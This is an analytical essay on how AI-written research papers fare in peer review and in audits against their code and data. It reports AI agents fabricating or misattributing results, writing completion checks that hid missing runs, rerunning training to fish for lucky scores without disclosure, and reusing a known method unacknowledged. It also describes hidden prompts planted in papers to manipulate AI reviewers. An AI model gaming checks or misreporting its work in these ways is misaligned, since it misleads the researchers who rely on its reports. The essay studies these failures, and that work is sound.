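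Newer models write more fluently, and a reviewer that sees only the manuscript may reward that. Lange and colleagues provide some evidence that the scores measure more than style. They had the new system run 70 research projects on five tasks, each with a numerical target such as lower prediction error. Papers from newer models again tended to score higher, though the trend was clearer for Claude than for GPT models. The choice of coding agent mattered less than the model. Papers that reported better final performance also tended to get better reviews (correlation 0.44).

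The link is moderate, and it nearly disappeared on one of the five tasks. Both studies used o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, as the reviewer. By 2026 it was reviewing papers from much stronger models. I expect such a reviewer to notice a missing baseline more reliably than a subtle mistake in the experiment.

### How much one acceptance proves

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment also shows how much acceptance depends on luck. The conference sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. According to Yamada and colleagues, both committees accepted 99 papers, both rejected 462, and they split on 203. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. In a smaller version of the experiment in 2014, the committees also disagreed on about a quarter of the papers.

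Luck of this kind helps anyone who submits often. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it 17% of the time. Assuming independent decisions, someone who submitted ten papers of that standard would have about an 85% chance of getting at least one accepted, and could then announce the success without mentioning the rejections. Machine-written papers may be worse than the average paper NeurIPS rejects, which would lower the odds, but they are much quicker to produce.

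The developers respond that they have no hidden rejections. Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers to one venue and reported all three results, while Intology and Lange and colleagues each say they submitted only one paper. The ICLR test is the most convincing because the organisers knew about it beforehand.

Selection before submission is a harder objection to dismiss. Even if the system would have written the same three papers without filtering, someone still had to find them among the 37 manuscripts. Human researchers also abandon weak drafts, and nobody has published a comparable count for them, so it is fair to conclude that the workshop test measured the system together with the people who chose its best work.

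AI also writes some of the reviews. Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text, estimated that AI wrote about 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews in full, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026). Some conferences use AI openly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that AAAI-26, another large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred these reviews to human ones on technical accuracy, among other things.

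AI reviewers give less varied feedback than people do, and authors can trick them into raising a score, according to Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. The organisers of NeurIPS 2026 tried to catch referees who secretly relied on AI by hiding instructions in the papers so that a language model would use telltale phrases in its review, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. Some scientists complained that this erodes trust.

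### New rules for submissions

Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that ICLR's main conference requires authors to disclose their use of AI and does not allow purely AI-written papers. Sui said that conferences and journals usually have no reliable way to detect AI-written work, so the ban depends mostly on authors' honesty. The ban prevents anyone from openly repeating the 2025 workshop test at the main conference without an exemption.

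Other venues have made it harder to submit in bulk. IJCAI, a general AI conference, introduced a submission fee for 2026, and AAAI removes weak papers in a first stage of review to save referees' time. The preprint server arXiv does not referee papers, but in October 2025 its computer science section stopped taking surveys and position papers that had not already passed peer review. It blamed a flood of submissions that language models had made easy to write.

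### Could mass submissions distort acceptance rates?

A large number of weak submissions might also help other papers get accepted. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* that many conferences accept a nearly constant share of submissions. From 2021 to 2025, NeurIPS accepted 25.5% on average, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, although submissions grew rapidly. If a conference keeps its acceptance rate constant, each extra submission adds a fraction of a place, even if the paper is worthless.

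Suppose a conference accepts a share α of everything it receives. It gets N_h papers from people and N_a machine-written ones, and it rejects all the machine-written ones. The human papers then fill every place, and their acceptance rate becomes

α × (1 + N_a / N_h).

If a conference accepts 25% of all submissions, adding one machine-written paper that is rejected for every five human ones would raise the acceptance rate for human papers to 30%. Someone could therefore improve the odds for a few papers they care about by flooding the conference with papers meant to be rejected. The rate would also rise without anyone intending it if enough people submitted weak machine-written papers, hoping some would be accepted.

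It looks inefficient as a deliberate scheme. At a conference with 30,000 human submissions, an attacker would need 6,000 extra papers to gain those five percentage points, and every other author would benefit equally. An attacker with ten genuine papers could expect half an additional acceptance on average. The scheme also works only if the organisers keep their usual acceptance rate after receiving thousands of obviously poor papers. Past rates stayed stable as human submissions grew, but that doesn't show what organisers would do in this case. Acceptance rates also vary more at some conferences than at NeurIPS, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points at AAAI.

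The burden on referees is a more immediate problem, because they have to read the bad papers whether or not anyone gains from them. Shan and colleagues doubt that software can screen those papers out. Detectors wrongly flag human writing, especially by non-native English speakers, and authors can reword a text until it passes. A manual check before review would mostly move the work from referees to the conference chairs.

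Their most direct remedy is for a conference to announce a range for the number of papers it will accept, so that extra submissions would not create more places. However, the conference would have to reject good papers in an unusually strong year, and its organisers would have to stop treating the acceptance rate as a sign of prestige.

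## Large collections of machine-written papers checked against their code and data

Conference tests cover only the few papers that somebody chose to submit, and the referees rarely look at the code. Two studies from 2026 instead included the weak papers along with the good ones, and their graders could open the code, logs and data behind each paper. One study covers the 166 papers from the public run of FARS, and the other covers the 117 from ResearchArena.

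### How reviewers rated the FARS papers

Analemma recruited reviewers through an open call on social media. Of the 583 people who applied, it chose 88 with refereeing experience, most of them PhD students, and 55 of these wrote at least one review. Reviewers picked papers in their own fields, with at most three reviewers per paper. Between 21 March and 12 April 2026 they wrote 282 usable reviews of 140 papers. The other 26 papers got none.

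The reviewers scored the papers on ICLR's scale, where 6 is the acceptance mark. Their rubric did not penalise short papers, and it counted a sound experiment that refuted its hypothesis as a full contribution. Even so, Tang and colleagues report a mean rating of 3.17, and no reviewer gave any paper more than a 6.

| Rating | Share of reviews | Share of these reviews that flagged an integrity problem |
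|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 17.7% | 2.0% |
| 8 or 10 | none | – |

Sixteen papers, or 11% of those reviewed, averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Among the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, only 2 averaged 6. One or two would be expected to do so by chance if reviewers' ratings of the same paper were unrelated. The 11% is therefore probably much too high as an estimate of the share of FARS papers a conference would accept.

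Three of the better papers each received review scores of 6, 6 and 4. One reports a negative result about Attention Sorting, a method that reorders the documents in a language model's prompt. Earlier work had shown that repeating the sort helps, and the paper found that correcting the model's bias towards certain positions does not explain the gain. Reviewers praised it for testing a claim that could have turned out either way.

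The panel was not fully independent, because two of the listed reviewers, Xiangkun Hu and Xiangyang Liu, are also authors of the FARS paper. Favouritism towards their own system would have raised the ratings, so it can't explain why they are so low. In about three quarters of the reviews, the reviewer disclosed using a language model, mostly to polish the wording or summarise.

### Why contribution mattered more than presentation

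Presentation had the highest mean sub-score (2.46 out of 4), followed by soundness and then contribution (2.00). No paper received the top mark for contribution.

The contribution score also predicted the overall rating best, with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for soundness and 0.45 for presentation. Contribution on its own accounts for about 55% of the variation in ratings (the square of its correlation), and presentation for about 20%.

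This is probably because a language model writes about equally well whether or not it has anything new to report. Tang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to sort the reviewers' comments by subject. Reviewers praised the writing in 40% of reviews that gave a score of 0 or 2 and in 36% of those that gave a 6, while praise for novelty rose from 22% to 54%.

Complaints about the experiments don't separate good papers from bad ones either, because they appear in 93% of all reviews, including all 50 that gave a score of 6. The two most common complaints were that the paper tested too few datasets or domains and that its results might not hold in other settings.

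The correlations partly reflect how people fill in forms, since the same reviewer gave the sub-scores and the overall rating and may have raised all of them for a paper they liked. Contribution is also close in meaning to overall quality. The comments are better evidence because they show that reviewers found well-written papers at every level.

### Eight kinds of integrity failure

Tang and colleagues told their reviewers not to assume good faith and to check each paper's claims against its files for eight kinds of failure. The table shows how many reviews describe each kind, and how many of those reviews also recorded a formal integrity violation.

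| Kind of failure | What it covers | Reviews describing it | Also recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design | Leaked test data, unequal comparisons, hidden bad runs | 64 | 22 |
| Internal inconsistency | Different numbers for the same quantity | 37 | 19 |
| Language and reasoning | Vague generalities, confident errors | 31 | 4 |
| Invented methods or baselines | Text describes one model, code runs another | 22 | 20 |
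| Fabricated results | Numbers that contradict the logs or have no source | 21 | 16 |
| Invented citations | Nonexistent papers, or real ones that don't support the claim | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical and logical errors | Proofs with unjustified steps | 7 | 3 |
| False novelty | Known results presented as new | 5 | 1 |

Forty-seven reviews recorded a violation, covering 39 papers (28% of those reviewed). At least one of the eight problems was described in 124 reviews. Under the review guide, only deception and text that contradicts the files counted as violations. An unfair comparison often counted only as a weakness, and a misspelled author name on a real reference did not count at all.

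Tang and colleagues conclude that violations are concentrated in the weakest papers, because the violation rates in the ratings table fall as ratings rise. The grading itself partly causes this pattern, since a reviewer who finds an invented number will mark the paper down for it.

The true share of papers with violations could well be higher than 28%, because many papers had only one reviewer and reviewers of the same paper did not always notice the same problems. One of the three papers with ratings of 6, 6 and 4 proposes a rule for choosing which layers of a language model should attend to the whole text. Although one reviewer flagged concerns about its files, it is among the few papers that Analemma sent to a preprint server.

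### ResearchArena's three checks

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell published their study in May 2026. They tested three agents: Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running Kimi K2.5. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics. Five topics, such as compilers and operating systems, needed only ordinary processors, and the other eight, such as computer vision and privacy, needed a GPU.

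The papers then went through three checks:

- **The manuscript alone.** The Stanford Agentic Reviewer is a publicly available AI system that reads a manuscript and scores it on a ten-point scale modelled on ICLR's. It does not see the code or data.
- **The manuscript and the artifacts.** All three agents reviewed all 117 papers, including their own, and could read the files but not change them. Their instructions were to compare every number in the tables with the saved results, confirm that the logs showed real training runs, and look up the references online. A fake reference or a mismatched number was grounds for automatic rejection.
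- **Human inspection.** Two of the study's authors together examined each paper, its files and the AI reviews. They concentrated on integrity because a number either matches the results file or doesn't, whereas people disagree about what counts as novel.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the Stanford reviewer on 102 FARS papers and 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025, half of which had been accepted. The reviewer does not give an accept-or-reject decision, so they judged from each review's wording whether it amounted to a recommendation to accept.

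| Papers | Stanford reviewer's mean score | Stanford reviews recommending acceptance | Mean score from AI reviewers with the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted | 5.59 | 76% | – |
| Human, rejected | 5.34 | 52% | – |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 41% | 4.60 |
| FARS | 5.06 | 22% | – |
| Codex | 4.93 | 13% | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 5% | 3.38 |

### What a good score on the manuscript is worth

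Claude Code's score of 5.45 is slightly above the human average of 5.42, which weights the accepted and rejected papers by ICLR's acceptance rate. This is weak evidence of quality because the Stanford reviewer is poor at separating good papers from bad. Its mean scores for accepted and rejected human papers differ by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for the conference referees' scores on the same papers.

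This comparison favours the referees, because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted. But 0.25 is small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.75), so a paper can match the human average here and still be far from acceptance.

The recommendations are somewhat more informative than the scores, with a balanced accuracy of 62%. Claude Code does worse on them, with the Stanford reviewer recommending acceptance for 41% of its papers, compared with 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected.

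The Stanford reviewer was similarly lenient when Tang and colleagues ran it on the FARS papers, giving a mean score of 5.00 compared with the human reviewers' 3.23, averaged by paper. It also rated FARS above six earlier systems, including the original AI Scientist, which scored 2.29. This ranking is only rough, because three of those systems contributed six papers or fewer and all seven systems worked on different problems.

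### The verdict with the files open

AI reviewers with access to the artifacts scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower than the Stanford reviewer had, Codex's 0.42 points lower, and Kimi Code's 0.86 points lower.

The reviewers also changed, so it is unclear how much of these drops came from giving them the files. Codex gave the 117 papers an average score of 2.9, Claude Code 4.0 and Kimi Code 5.7. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, the score for Claude Code's papers would have risen to 6.2. Zhang and colleagues did not have the same agents score the manuscripts without the files, or score human-written papers with them.

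The agents showed no general tendency to favour their own work, and Kimi Code rated Claude Code's papers above its own. Codex's case is less clear, because it rated its own papers a full point above Claude Code's, while the other two agents preferred Claude Code's. Codex may have favoured its own style, or penalised Claude Code more heavily for numbers that didn't match the files.

The scores by topic also provide some evidence that access to the files affected the reviews. The Stanford reviewer scored Codex's and Kimi Code's papers higher on GPU topics than on the others. The reviewers with access to the files scored Kimi Code's papers half a point lower on GPU topics, and Codex's about the same on both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that studies in fields like vision are easier to make look good, because they have familiar benchmarks and more figures, but harder to run correctly.

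Only one of the 117 papers averaged a score of 6 from the AI reviewers. That paper, by Claude Code, was about merging similar parts of an image to make vision models faster. The human inspectors concluded that none of the papers reached the standard of a leading conference. They knew that all the papers were machine-written and did not inspect human papers the same way, so their verdict is less rigorous than a blind test. The faults they found in the files are easier to confirm than that verdict.

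### Fabrication, small experiments and abandoned plans

The rates of these faults varied enormously between agents.

| Share of papers with the fault | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings that don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Mismatch between plan and execution | 18% | 21% | 33% |

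Zhang and colleagues call the faults in the top two rows fabrication, but they define it broadly. A paper counts if its text gives a different setting from its code, and a reference to a real paper counts as fake if its bibliographic details are wrong. The FARS guide treats wrong author names and years as harmless, so the two studies' rates are not comparable.

Some papers simply made up their results. One Kimi Code paper proposed a way for a vision model to adapt to new images while in use. The benchmark scores were written into its code, which generated each supposed run by picking random values around them. The paper also reported analyses for which no code existed. The AI reviewers caught enough of this to give the paper an average score of 2.67.

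The AI reviewers were less reliable at catching exaggeration. A Claude Code paper on compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, claimed tests on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. The reviewers had access to those files and instructions to reject papers for much less serious problems, yet they gave the paper 5.33, well above Claude Code's average.

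An experiment is underpowered if it is too small to support its claim, for example because it uses one small dataset or a single random seed. Codex often avoided fabrication by attempting little. In one study it tested a single image model on one standard dataset of small images, which is too little to support a general conclusion. Better hardware might not have helped, since a rerun on faster chips did not raise Codex's scores.

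An audit can catch a planned experiment or baseline that is missing from the code, but it can miss something important that the agent left out of the plan. A Claude Code paper on data-cleaning software closely resembled an existing study, ShapleyPipe, but neither cited it nor compared results with it. Checking the paper against its own files would not reveal this omission, because the agent had failed to read the study and so left it out of the plan.

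### The same kind of audit on newer models

Tang and colleagues don't name the language models that ran FARS, but reviewing began in March 2026, so the models were probably no newer than ResearchArena's. A later audit, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers nine more recent models. Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 resulting problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and every experiment could run on a computer.

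Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a list of requirements for the new paper. It had no time limit, and the researchers restarted it up to five times if it stopped before finishing. GPT-6 Astra then judged each paper four times against the code and logs. To pass the integrity check, a paper had to meet all of its integrity criteria, which averaged about 18 per paper.

| Model | Integrity criteria met | Papers meeting all of them, out of 15 |
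|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 |

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed. The standard is strict, because one wrong detail fails a paper. If papers could miss a tenth of the criteria, 13 papers by GPT-6 Astra would pass, as would nine each by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The other six models would still have no passing papers, so the strict standard doesn't explain their results.

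None of the 135 papers met all the scientific conditions either. In 128 cases, the agent left out required files or records, such as a plan time-stamped before the experiments. 83 papers also missed scientific targets that the scientists had set.

The best models have improved, though not with every release. Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse on the integrity criteria than Opus 4.8, but Opus 5.5 met about 30 percentage points more of them than Opus 5.

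Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to see how the failures arose. In 58 of them, the agent accepted its own checks too easily. Claude Fable 5, for example, had planned to test four variants of a method at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all experiments were complete, but based it on the faulty schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 scheduled runs were complete, although four planned runs were missing. In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent found that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of trying again.

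### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a re-analysis of the same 135 papers, suggests that most of the wrong numbers behind failed integrity checks are misattributed rather than fabricated. The researchers traced 211 reported results from a sample of the papers by hand. They found the right source for 158, while 47 were real values from the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 had no source. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed.

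One paper credited its new method with a score that came from the baseline. Another reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the only matching value was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. Such errors may not be deliberate, but they can do as much damage as fabrication. Attributing a baseline's score to the new method, for example, can reverse a paper's conclusion.

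Unsupported numbers are also hard to catch automatically. A check that only searches the files for the reported number accepts 87% to 95% of them, because most appear somewhere in the files. Claude Opus 5.5 did better when it saw the same evidence as the human annotators, but still accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed values.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then repeats the search with slightly altered numbers to see whether a wrong value would have matched just as well. Of the 85 results it certified, 78 were correct. But it fails to certify most valid results, so an uncertified number needs a human check and isn't evidence of misconduct.

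Across 99 of the papers, the program certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven models. Claude Opus 5.5 had done well with the AI judge, but the program certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge checks only a few traceability criteria per paper, so the gap may arise because Opus 5.5 reports its headline numbers more carefully than the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues call this a hypothesis because they labelled too few of Opus 5.5's numbers to be sure.

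These results make it less likely that GPT-6 Astra came first in the audit only because it judged its own papers. The program uses no language model and also ranks the two OpenAI models highest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again, and it too found OpenAI's the cleanest, but it passed 12 of the 30 on integrity where GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The order of the companies therefore looks more reliable than any particular pass rate.

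Comparing a paper with its saved results would not expose the Kimi Code paper with the preset scores, because the program had written those made-up scores to its files. Detecting them requires reading the code or running it again. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit that does both. It reruns the submitted solution to check the score, looks for code that breaks the task's rules, checks the references, and compares the paper's description of its method with the code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a similar tool, ReAgent, which searches the code for evidence of each claim and then runs the code. The rerun in *ScientistOne* depends on an official scoring program for each task, which the FARS and ResearchArena papers lack because the agents designed their own experiments.

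## Experts grading AI attempts at their own research questions

Auditing a paper against its code and data can show that its numbers are real, but not whether the researcher picked a test that could settle the question or gave up on an idea too early. The best judges of those choices are people who have spent months on the same question. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues asked such people to grade an AI agent's attempt at their question.

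They call the method a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it can't find the answer online or remember it from training. The paper's authors then grade the result as if they were refereeing it for a conference.

### Two questions and six days

The Princeton-led team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, by a group including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about whether a language model's personality can be split into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The TabPFN paper, by a group including researchers at the University of Toronto, covers how to detect when a certain kind of neural network has become unreliable.

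The authors wrote out their questions without hinting at a promising approach, and helped set budgets they thought sufficient. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from any company. For each question, it had $3,000 of API credit, separate credit for renting GPUs, its own virtual machine and open access to the web. It could start subagents, further copies of the model with their own tasks. One subagent saw only the finished PDF and reviewed it on a NeurIPS form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

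The original deadline was 120 hours. Both agents handed in drafts that their own reviewer had rated a "Weak Reject", along with a list of what they would do with more time, so the researchers gave them another 24 hours. The researchers also fixed a bug in OpenClaw and told the agents to rewrite their papers to be more readable, but gave no advice on either research question.

### From first hypothesis to negative result

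TabPFN is a neural network that classifies the rows of a table. Given labelled example rows and new rows, it predicts the new labels in a single pass, with no further training. Its accuracy can fall unnoticed if the new data drift away from the examples, because the true labels often arrive late or never. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The alarm also had to rely on a property specific to this kind of network, so that the same idea would fail or do worse on an ordinary model.

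The agent started with signals from inside the network, such as its attention to the labelled examples. This was a sensible start, and Viet Nguyen, who wrote the review for the original authors, had begun in a similar way. But within the first fourteen hours, the agent had ruled out all six approaches it considered. It tested them mostly on real datasets that it had shifted artificially. With more than 100 hours left, it gave up on building the alarm and set out to argue that these internal signals offer no advantage. It committed to this conclusion about 40 hours earlier than its own schedule required.

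The agent then spent days defending the negative result. It repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory, and went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in another "Weak Reject". A test on a second network seemed to reverse the finding, but the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. After the extension it submitted a final draft, which its own reviewer still rated a "Weak Reject".

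The paper made three main claims:

- No alarm can detect a change that affects only the relation between inputs and labels.
- Signals from inside the network work no better than methods that suit any model.
- A simple alarm based on the network's predictions beats two published detectors.

The first claim follows almost directly from the task, because the alarm receives new data without labels and so cannot detect a change in the labels alone. Nguyen rejected the second as a "proof by example", because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that every signal would fail, though in Nguyen's experience the signals the agent tried do not work. The third claim held on artificial shifts. On real shifts, the alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and the paper did not compare the alarm with the published detectors. Nguyen also considered the alarm a copy of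 existing methods.

The agent's own reviewer had already raised the objection to the second claim, that six failed statistics don't rule out an advantage, but the agent kept the claim.

### The authors' grades

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
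| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Originality received the highest mark on the Personas form and tied for the highest on the other. On these forms, a paper is original if its methods or results differ from earlier work. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, thought the approach and some results were new, though mostly built on earlier research. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. In one unexpected result, the agent found that training a model only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. Nguyen gave the other paper a 2 for originality because it offered little more than new test data for established methods.

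Even so, Kapoor told *Nature* that the system lacked scientific originality overall, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of the journal's news report. Several of Kapoor's co-authors disagreed. The two uses of the word are compatible, because Kapoor meant original insight, not whether a method had been published before. An agent can easily produce a combination that nobody has published. Both papers failed mainly because their experiments did not support a worthwhile conclusion.

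### Five recurring failures

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of both runs and found five recurring failures: poor judgement about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the design, persistence with dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift from instructions.

The agent in the Personas run clearly showed poor judgement. It studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) that it seemed to have picked by hand, and Africa noted that the results did not hold up when the agent tested ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. But it had also trained the model on text typical of the trait, so a high count might only show that the model had learned the vocabulary.

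The agents' reviewers caught many of these problems, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats or claiming less, even though they needed a better experiment. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". One reason may be that the AI reviews listed fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Both agents also relied too heavily on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the lenient tool from the ResearchArena study, which recommended accepting early drafts.

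Neither agent restarted its project. They reran experiments and added checks but did not fundamentally change direction after the first day. OpenClaw let them start a subagent with no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. The task may also have discouraged starting over, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

The agents also misjudged how long the work would take. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration with three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours, when the first gave a promising result. Both agents left more than half of their API credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn how long research takes from human writing, and so underestimate how much an agent can do in an hour.

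The agents followed instructions less closely as the runs went on. They acknowledged the rules about exploration early but later ignored them. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. These lapses likely happened because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold has to keep condensing earlier text during a run of several days.

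These five labels overlap, and two runs are too few to separate them. An agent that sticks with a bad approach may lack judgement, imagination or the ability to back out, and the co-authors disagree about which it was. The pattern matches some earlier work. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave agents four machine-learning ideas, three of which failed during implementation or evaluation. They too list lost context and weak scientific taste among the causes. But their agents declared success despite obvious failures, while the agents in the shadow evaluations readily gave up their more marketable claims.

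### What the agents did well

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments on rented GPUs, fetched reviews by web and email, and typeset complete papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was the OpenClaw bug. The literature reviews impressed both graders, but little of that reading reached the final papers. The Personas paper had 16 references, compared with 52 in the human version.

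The researchers also found no significant reward hacking, which here means deceiving a reviewer with an attractive but unsupported result. In five cases a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to check, caught each one before the final draft. One agent carelessly saved an access token, a kind of password, in its code repository.

Before the runs, twelve collaborators predicted what would happen. They knew the scaffold but not the research questions. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%, and answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%. One of the twelve gave no answer for most of the specific events.

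| Prediction | Expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | It did |
| It gets stuck in a loop of errors it can't fix | 9 of 11 | It did not |
| It reports results selectively | 7 of 11 | The log review found no deception |
| The final paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | It did |
| It misreports or lies about an experiment | 4 of 11 | Only subagents did, and the main agent caught them |

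The collaborators were therefore too pessimistic about engineering and honesty and mostly right about shortcuts. Selective reporting is harder to judge than the table suggests, because Africa thought the results clearly came from choices made after the fact, which can mislead readers even if an agent hides nothing.

### How much two rejections prove

Two papers can't show how often agents fail at open-ended research. Both questions came from empirical machine learning, and a less ambitious question might have suited the agent better.

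The graders were not independent either. They knew an AI had written the papers, they had their own answers to the questions, and they are co-authors of the evaluation. Stephan Rabanser belongs to its core team and to the group behind the TabPFN paper. Africa complained in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which is the bias one would worry about, although Africa said the remark wouldn't go in a formal review. The team's two senior members acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, and they would like to add people who disagree with them to the core team.

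None of this would lower a strong paper's grade to 1 out of 6. Anyone can check that a paper has too many pages, or that six failed attempts don't prove something impossible. The logs and paper from the Personas run are public, but the researchers withheld those from the TabPFN run because the human paper had not come out. Outsiders were therefore least able to check the TabPFN grade, which was the harshest.

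I worry more about the missing human comparison. The original authors worked for months and used far more GPU time, and nobody gave a PhD student six days to work on the same question. NeurIPS had not yet decided on the two human papers when the study appeared, so their scores weren't available for comparison either. The grades show that the agent's papers were well below the standard of a leading conference, but we don't know how a person would have done under the same conditions.

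The other main objection is that a better scaffold would have helped. Cong Lu, who helped create The AI Scientist, told *Nature* that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter scaffold would easily fix some of its problems. Kirgis and colleagues had already tried some improvements. After two trial runs, they turned on extended reasoning, which improved the literature reviews and made the writing clearer. They also had Claude Fable 5 redesign the scaffold, but it made sweeping changes based on single incidents and did little to fix the underlying problems.

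Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the TabPFN task with a different model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, using the "ultra" mode, which coordinates several agents. If the agent stopped early, a program sent it a new review and a prompt to continue. The agent still ran experiments that were too small, contributed nothing new and ended with a negative finding. It did find a real dataset with shifts over time or place, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial shifts. They report no grade from the original authors for this paper.

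This repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures, but it doesn't resolve Lu's objection, because Codex is also a general-purpose scaffold. A program that enforces the page limit and the exploration period would certainly reduce some of the drift. I doubt it would supply the missing judgement, because FARS has a separate program to enforce its plans and its papers still got their lowest marks for contribution.

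### A similar test with a numerical target

Kirgis and colleagues planned to test more papers with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Two of these models have also taken InnovationEval, a similar test from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The agents had to invent a better method of post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its main training. Epoch compared their gains with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. A method counts as original if it is new to the model, even if people already know it, and it must also improve the scores.

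Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Epoch lowered this to 15% after accounting for the method's slower training and excluding gains that broke the task's terms. Fable 5 achieved none of them. This may understate what Fable 5 can do, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

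Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one came out well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention them in its write-up. Yet in the repeat of the TabPFN task, Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Sol probably behaved differently because of the task, since a lucky rerun raises a numerical score but does little to improve a paper that a referee will read.

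Epoch also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so knowing the idea was not enough. This qualifies Li's finding that ideas account for most of the gap between human- and machine-written economics papers, because in machine learning an agent can also have a good idea and drop it too early.

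### When agents choose the question

A shadow evaluation gives the agent a question that experts already consider worth asking. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) instead let the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol running in Codex, choose the question. The instructions suggested only the broad area of social problems that could be studied with open data.

The agent followed a set procedure:

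1. It wrote down the first three questions that came to mind and marked them as obvious, which capped their score for non-obviousness at 2 out of 5.
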